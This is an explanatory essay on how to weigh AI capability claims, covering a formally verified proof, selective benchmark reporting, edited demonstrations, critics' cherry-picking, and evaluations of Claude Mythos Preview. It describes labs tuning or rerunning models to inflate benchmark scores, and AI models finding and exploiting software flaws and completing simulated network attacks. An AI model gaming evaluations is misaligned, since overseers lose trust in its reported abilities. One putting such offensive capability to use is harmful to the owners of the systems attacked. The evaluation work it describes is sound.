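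The kernel, a small piece of software, checks each inference against the rules of logic. An author can switch the kernel off while the code compiles, so the program runs the finished proof through it again from the start. Because of this check, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. An error in the kernel could still let a false proof through, and Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written kernels in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The same article distinguishes Lean's checker, which follows fixed rules, from Claude, which is a statistical system, in response to the worry that one computer is checking another's work.

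On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Mint (2026) reports that they used Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. They also worked from an inert export, a copy of the proof that cannot run any malicious code hidden in the original. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks, in which all 175,187 of the proof's modules passed and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms.

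The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. That is no reason for doubt, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Someone who distrusted everything Anthropic said could accept the theorem a day after the announcement.

### What a correct proof leaves open

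The certificate covers the theorem, not Claude's part in finding it. Alpöge says that he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with one idea, a choice of length for a chain of steps in the argument, and that he admits he has not mastered some of the mathematics involved. His account is plausible, since he had reasons to play up Claude's share as an employee and to play it down as a mathematician, but it is one person's account and the Lean code cannot confirm it.

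Anthropic's customers should not assume they could do the same. The announcement did not say which version of Claude Alpöge used, and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that he described a research collaboration, not a procedure that a subscriber could repeat. A finished proof also doesn't show how much the computing cost or how many attempts failed. Alpöge mentions more than 250,000 pages of work with AI.

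A checker also cannot establish whether the ideas were new. OpenAI's ten results from August came with Lean proofs, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called them "big news" and ranked them above the unit distance result. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, although OpenAI had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September, OpenAI's model settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied any wrongdoing, and checking the proof again would not help to settle the dispute.

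Skill in mathematics may not carry over to other work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can test a formal proof as it goes and try again when a step fails. Few jobs allow this. METR found that models were improving fast on tasks a computer can check but could not design a useful test of AI, which fits this worry. The Riemann proof is strong evidence about abstract reasoning, so observers should give somewhat more credence to claims about other technical fields. Claims about office work or management need their own evidence.

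### The missing denominator

In a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that labs announce their successes but not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call the result "a numerator without a denominator". A theorem is just as true whether the model solved ten problems out of ten or ten out of ten thousand, but an observer should be far more confident in the first case that the model will solve another problem.

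In its August announcement, for example, OpenAI put the computing cost of finding its ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without success. An expert made the same objection in Science Media Centre España's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. Willison took the figure as the cost of each problem, while the expert seems to have taken it as the total.

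On 6 October 2026 OpenAI supplied much of the missing information when it released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, and disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) set out the main figures in *On mass-produced math*. The 372 families come to about 9% of the problems posed. OpenAI counted 63% of the families, or around 234, as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed. Most of the rest were solutions to special cases.

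These rates are remarkably high for open research problems, and the release covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. They are also far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Both figures could be accurate if the sets of problems differed in difficulty, so an observer needs to know which problems a rate refers to. The model may also have solved more problems than these rates reflect, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

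The cost figures need the same care. OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That estimate covers only the successful attempts. If each failure cost as much, OpenAI spent nearly eleven times that per published family, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. Even the higher figure is cheap for a research result, but most readers would remember the lower estimate.

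The strength of the evidence also varied within the release. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. This step was much easier for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had a definition of it.

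OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it published the prompts for only ten results. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the work. Six weeks later, he documented that the Riemann proof was sound. He applied the same standard to both companies, believing what he could run and reserving judgement on the rest.

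Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI models on a fixed set of problems, so that failures were counted as well as successes. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his website that were still open in August 2026, selecting them for interest and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

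The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it eventually solved five of the 68. One successful attempt cost only $47, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved. A press release could truthfully have reported only the five solutions and the $47.

A critic could misuse these numbers too. The models had to write their proofs in Lean as well as find them, which can be a huge task in itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the example of the unit distance proof, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A score of 3% under a $300 limit may therefore understate what a model can do, and an observer can infer little from it about what a lab can achieve by spending millions.

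### Checking by multiplication

Some results are easy to check without a proof assistant like Lean. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and cryptographers published a series of them as a factoring challenge. In February 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits. Finding the factors took a great deal of computing, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying them together and comparing the result with the published number. If a lab announces that its model has factored a larger RSA number, outsiders can check the factors the same way, whatever the lab's reputation, though this won't show how much of the work the model did.

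## Reading test scores and demonstrations

Anyone can check the factors of an RSA number by multiplying them, but a benchmark score has no such quick check. It depends on how someone ran the test as well as on the model, and a lab that reports its own score chooses most of the conditions. An observer should ask five questions:

1. Who ran the test? A lab testing its own model can repeat a disappointing run or leave out a benchmark that went badly. An outside group has less reason to do either.
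2. Which version of the model took it? The version in an announcement may differ from the one that customers get.
3. How many attempts did the model have, with how much computing and what tools?
4. Could the questions have been in the training data? A model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out.
5. Which people set the human baseline? "Human level" can mean a typical volunteer or the best specialist in the field.

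Labs often put the answers in footnotes. If the answers are missing altogether, it is safest to read the score as the best result the lab could get.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, reported two results for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The results differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it reached 96.7% on that harness even with its reasoning setting at "none".

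Both scores are genuine. TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that any developer can use the same features, so the higher score may better show what a well-built product can do. But in its table, OpenAI compared that score with the 7.8% that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got using the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold improvement.

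The human baseline also needs checking. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median of only those who finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the baseline was originally the second-best player's performance. The foundation had a good reason to change this, since one lucky early choice could decide a player's result, but the median is easier to beat.

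OpenAI's own security tests show why the age of the questions matters. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Models may have read about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version, and Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or 11.5% when allowed more turns. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws could be harder and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Still, the 39% score is the better guide to what Astra could do with newly discovered flaws.

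### The best of 27

OpenAI also notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum made little difference on ARC-AGI-3, where the highest effort setting gave 98.6% and the best of the six settings gave 99.9%. It matters much more when scores are noisy and a company has many to choose from.

Suppose a company builds 27 equally good versions of a model and tests each one. Each score is the version's true ability plus some random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations too high. But the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977<sup>27</sup>, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is two standard deviations above the true value.

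| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of two million of these contests and found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased model versions on the site in March 2025, just before launching Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

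To see how much chance could affect a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The site's operators replied in Arena's *Our response* that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as visitors keep voting on the released model. They also objected to a simulation in which the gain reached 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. That objection is sound, because the gain in such a simulation is the spread multiplied by a figure like those in the table. The researchers' paper gives a gain of 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 in another.

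The operators' answer about the identical copies is weaker. They correctly said that the two scores lay within each other's margins of error, but a company that can choose between scores that differ only by chance will choose the higher one. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 21 points by chance. The operators' own figure implies a gain of about 10. Luck therefore added perhaps 10 to 20 points at first, enough to pass several close rivals but far less than 100.

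Some of the dispute was about definitions. The operators said that open models made up 40.9% of the site's activity, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for models whose makers publish everything and 29.7% for those whose makers publish only the trained model, which together nearly match the operators' figure. The two sides also disagreed about whether every company knew it could test privately. The operators cited a public policy from March 2024, while the researchers, several of whom worked for the competing developer Cohere, found no private tests by academic labs. The operators eventually agreed that when a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Selection was a real problem, though the study exaggerated its size, as the operators had argued.

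### Llama 4

Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena from the one it released, so luck does not explain the gap in their rankings. Willison's *Llama 4* reproduces Meta's announcement, which advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick that ranked second on the site. The Maverick that people could download ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please voters. That version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, and it fell to fifth place when the operators adjusted for style.

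The drop to 32nd looks worse than it was, because many models had nearly the same rating. Meta also denied a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms to start his own company, so his account should be treated with some caution, but it fits what outsiders had already found. An observer who asked which version was tested would have noticed the word "experimental" in the original announcement on the first day.

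### FrontierMath and o3

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, far more than any earlier model. OpenAI released o3 to the public four months later, and Epoch AI published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025). The released model scored about 10%, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025).

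OpenAI did get the higher score. Mark Chen, its head of research, had said it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model could do far more computing on each problem than usual. OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* adds that the two tests may have used different sets of problems, one of 180 and one of 290, and that the released o3 was a different model from the December one and used less computing.

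Extra computing could raise scores considerably. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* records that the December version scored 75.7% on an earlier puzzle test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The 25% was therefore some evidence of what OpenAI could do in December with a large budget, but little evidence of what a customer would get in April.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Its funding became public on the day it announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had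 not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was only a "verbal agreement", according to an Epoch AI statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

Outsiders can use withheld problems to test whether such access helped. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a trial of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, on a harder set of problems called Tier 4. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems. Over two runs, the model solved three of those (11%) and five of the 20 withheld problems (25%). The numbers are small, but they give no sign of cheating.

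The benchmark had a fault that neither side in the o3 dispute knew about. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had used 10% as a cautious estimate of the share of problems with errors. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Scores from before and after that release are not directly comparable.

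Scores on the corrected Tier 4 are now close to the maximum. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in Epoch AI's own test. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra. Anyone who concluded from o3's lower score in April 2025 that models were stuck at hard mathematics was proved badly wrong within about a year. But these problems have known answers, and Astra did far worse on Epoch AI's set of open Erdős problems.

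The private part of Tier 4 has only 41 problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and Astra's score of 97.6% means that it missed one. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared saved copies of the launch page. Within about three hours, OpenAI cut the score it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% (36 problems) to 78% (32), and it later raised it to 83% (34). OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the practice "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. But not all the changes favoured OpenAI, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a figure.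 A reader can ignore a five-point lead on this test, since it amounts to two problems.

### The 2025 Olympiad golds

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the contest's coordinators graded its entry by the same criteria as the students' work. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. The official grading was better evidence at first, but the difference soon mattered less because both companies published their proofs.

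The coordinators graded only the proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing the companies used, whether people had helped and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes this along with a warning from Terence Tao that what AI can do depends on how people test it. Neither Google's official certificate nor OpenAI's private graders could rule out that staff had picked the best of many attempts.

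The next year's contest gave stronger evidence of the ability itself. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules forbade any human help and the organisers did the grading.

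Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, made a different objection in 2025. He recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own Olympiad gold medal, he was in no position to help research mathematicians. He was right that a gold medal doesn't show an ability to do research. But his objection gave no reason to expect that AI would take long to develop that ability, and ten months later OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

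### What a demonstration can hide

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, appeared to watch a person's hands and talk with them in real time. Google told Bloomberg that it had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In one scene Gemini seemed to recognise rock, paper, scissors from a few silent gestures. According to Google's own written account, staff had given the model pictures of all three hand shapes together, with the hint that it was a game. The model could do the task, but with much more help than viewers saw.

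OpenAI was more open about its Astra videos in 2026. The videos show the model using a computer and give the time each task took. In a footnote, OpenAI says the times come from the actual runs and the clips are "edited excerpts". Viewers still cannot tell what OpenAI cut or how many runs it recorded.

A successful demonstration is weaker evidence that a model is reliable when the lab picked it from many runs. Suppose an unreliable model completes a task 10% of the time and a reliable one 90% of the time. If a lab records 20 runs and shows the best, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one success from the unreliable model and is practically certain to get one from the reliable model. A successful video is then only about 1.1 times as likely with the reliable model (the likelihood ratio), so it should hardly change anyone's mind. If the lab instead announces a single run in advance and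 shows whatever happens, a success is 9 times as likely with the reliable model.

A convincing demonstration therefore has these features:

- Unseen inputs. Someone outside the lab chooses the task after the lab has finished building the model, so that staff cannot rehearse it.
- No hidden human help. The lab publishes every prompt and the whole recording, and marks any point where a person stepped in.
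- Failures shown. The lab says how many times it ran the task and what happened each time.

ARC Prize's account of Astra comes close. ARC Prize tested Astra on games it keeps off the public list and published the score at every effort setting, the lowest being 17.5%. It separated out the runs in which Astra could write and run its own programs, because the human players had no such tools. Epoch AI was similarly careful with its Erdős problems. It did not count later, better-funded attempts towards the official score, and it recorded that Astra solved one problem in all six attempts but another in only one of three, a difference that a video of one success on each problem would not have shown.

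### Critics' failures under the same rules

A critic who posts a screenshot of a model's silly mistake has also selected a result. If a model fails 5% of the time, someone who tries 50 prompts has a 92% chance of finding at least one failure. One mistake refutes a claim that a model never makes it, but to show that the mistake is common, the critic has to say how many prompts worked.

In 2026 the makers of BridgeBench, a test of coding and false statements, announced that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude Opus 4.6. Its accuracy had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% in a new test, and its rank from second to tenth. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* describes the reply by Paul Calcraft, a computer scientist, who pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both tests shared, the result had barely changed, so the comparison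 was no evidence that the model had got worse. Critics would rightly have objected if a lab had claimed an improvement by changing the tasks in this way.

Some test failures are real but soon go out of date. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 earlier in 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 1%, and the best, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. The test was fair, and people could solve every game. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard harness. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people did, and it openly reported that it had been wrong.

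*Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* makes a good argument that a test asking only for final answers can miss a weakness in writing proofs. Its author found that o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, was worse at competition proofs than the author had been in ninth grade, though it scored 32% on FrontierMath. The example dated quickly, because two labs reached gold-medal level in July 2025 at the Olympiad, which requires proofs. A critic's example, like a lab's score, therefore needs the model's name and the date.

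Prompts designed to make a model fail show security staff what an attacker might find, because attackers also choose prompts for that purpose. But they are poor evidence about ordinary use unless the critic also tests ordinary questions.

The critics of Llama 4 produced a much stronger test. Meta advertised that Scout, the smaller model, could handle texts of up to 10 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The website Fiction.live asked models questions that required following the plot of long stories. At 120,000 tokens, Scout answered 15.6% correctly, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6%. The test addressed Meta's claim, and Gemini's score showed that the questions could be answered. Meta replied that services were still setting up the new models properly and that results would improve within days. Anyone could check that by rerunning the questions later.

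Outside testers make mistakes that hurt labs as well. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Scout 36 points on its overall index while its software was wrongly rejecting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When the company began accepting those answers, Scout's score rose to 43 with no change to the model.

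## Judging claims about systems outsiders cannot use

Fiction.live could test Llama 4 Scout because Meta had released it. When a lab doesn't release a model, an observer has only the lab's description, perhaps a report from an evaluator the lab gave access to, and the opinions of critics who mostly haven't used the model. Claims about a company's internal work are hard to judge for the same reason.

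### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It said that attackers could do severe damage with such a model, that it did not yet have safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs, and that defenders needed a head start. It promised to report publicly within 90 days.

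*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave technical details of a few of the software flaws that the model had found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The team also repeated an experiment in which a model had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. But more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed, so the team withheld their details and conceded that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify".

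Objections followed within days. Gary Marcus guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but credited Anthropic with restraint for holding it back. He was harsher in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had made the test easier by turning off "sandboxing" (a browser's protective barriers), that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. Yann LeCun, who had left Meta by then, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made the narrower complaint that the announcement was vague and left out the measurements outsiders would need to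 verify it, according to Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*.

LeCun was replying to AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that AISLE had given the flaws Anthropic showcased to small, cheap open models, which "recovered much of the same analysis". But AISLE's test was much easier than Anthropic's. AISLE showed the models the relevant code and gave them hints, while Anthropic had asked Mythos to find a flaw somewhere in a large program. Even with this help, only one of eight models fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. When another security company, Semgrep, gave leading models the right files without hints, none found that flaw or the other one Semgrep tried.

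### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few outside bodies that could test Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the second, a model has to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

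The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn treated the model's three successes in ten attempts as a sign of weakness, but ten attempts are too few to establish its success rate.

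Suppose the model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent. The chance of exactly k successes in ten attempts is then

10! / (k! (10 − k)!) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>10 − k</sup>

The 95% confidence interval for p runs from roughly 7%, where three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, to roughly 65%, where three or fewer would be equally unlikely. Three successes prove that the model can do the task, which is what matters most to a defender. Even at 7%, an attacker who could make 30 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success, though on a real network the failed attempts might expose the attacker.

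The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the simulation in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 3% to 56%. The scores were compatible with the two models being equally good, as some people concluded, but also with one being several times more reliable than the other.

### The retest, and what later evidence showed

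In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a second round of tests, using a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had finished the second simulation before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the first tests had used an early version, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. People who compared GPT-5.5 with the early version had a reasonable case, but their comparison did not cover the model Anthropic had announced.

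Six successes against three is weak evidence on its own. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. Epoch AI had much more evidence, combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. It found the April version about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

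LeCun's dismissal was therefore wrong, and so was Marcus's "incrementally better", at least for exploiting flaws. Marcus's other two points were stronger. The 181 Firefox attacks targeted the browser's JavaScript engine, not the whole browser with its sandbox. Carlini and colleagues did describe another attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, but readers could not check it. AISI found that, on its cyber tasks, the best open-weight models matched closed models released four or five months earlier. It added that this did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview's jump.

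Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million worth of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Vicens reports in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated* that a researcher with early access told Reuters AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months or years.

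In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier said in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The best outside test contradicts him. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well for less money, so customers had less reason to be impressed than benchmarks suggest.

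Quinn reports that critics also objected to the word "thousands", saying Anthropic had extrapolated from fewer than 200 flaws reviewed by hand. The experts who reviewed those 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. A random sample of 198 would be large enough, with a margin of error of only four or five percentage points, but outsiders could not tell whether these reports were typical.

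It probably wasn't. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be that severe. They therefore agreed with the model's rating on 69% of the real flaws, well short of 89%. If the 62.4% rate holds for all 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical in open-source software, nearly 3,900 are that severe, so "thousands" was right even after a discount of more than a third.

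The people who maintain the software discounted the ratings further. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent, with 421 fixed flaws on its dashboard and only 202 in its detailed list.

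"Real" can mean several things too. Anthropic (2026) reported that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% of them. That month Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, received 45 supposed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service, which does not say what model it uses. He wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. A company would naturally say that 91% of the reports identified a real problem, while a critic would say that 11% identified a vulnerability, and both statements would be true.

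On 9 June Anthropic released a version of the model to the public, and Marcus felt vindicated. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he called the pattern "Scare, hype, release" and compared it with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay releasing its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had safeguards. According to the wiki mythos.one, the public version, Claude Fable 5, is the same underlying model but passes risky requests, including those about cybersecurity, to a weaker one. Marcus also pointed out that the world had not ended, but this is hardly evidence either way. Few people had been able to use the model, so two quiet months were likely whether or not it was dangerous.

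### When silence is bad news

Schneier's complaint that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'" raises the general question of how much an observer should hold it against a lab that it won't show its evidence. The classic answer comes from two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

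Suppose the quality of labs' models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each lab can easily prove its model's quality. If every lab stays silent, observers will assume the average, 50. A lab whose model rates 80 then gains by proving it, and so does every other lab above 50. Once those labs have done so, the silent ones average only 25, so every lab above 25 now gains by proving its quality too. This repeats until only the worst labs have nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling. If a lab could easily prove its claim but doesn't, observers should take that as a bad sign.

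The conclusion weakens if showing is costly, as Robert Verrecchia demonstrated in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Say that proof costs a lab the equivalent of c points of quality, and that labs below some threshold t stay silent. Observers will then guess that a silent lab's model is worth t/2. A lab exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If a lab loses 10 points by providing proof, labs that score below 20 stay silent, and observers should guess that a silent lab scores 10. If the loss is 30 points, labs below 60 stay silent, and observers should guess 30. If the loss is 50 or more, no lab speaks, so observers learn nothing from silence.

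The security risk of publishing evidence also depends on how capable the model is. A lab could safely publish all its records if its model had found no serious flaws, but not if it had found a thousand unpatched ones. Anthropic's refusal to publish the details was therefore about as likely if its claims were true as if they were false, and perhaps more likely. Trade secrets are similar, since a training method is more valuable to competitors if it works well. A speaker may also have no evidence to show. Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this possibility lets those with bad news stay silent and be mistaken for those with no news. A company that says nothing about how much AI speeds up its staff may never have measured it.

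But these excuses apply to only some ways of sharing evidence. A lab can let a public body test its model in confidence with little downside and without telling attackers anything. If Anthropic had also refused to let AISI test its model, observers should have become much more suspicious. When a lab says it can't publish something, it is useful to ask what it could have shown with little downside, and to whom.

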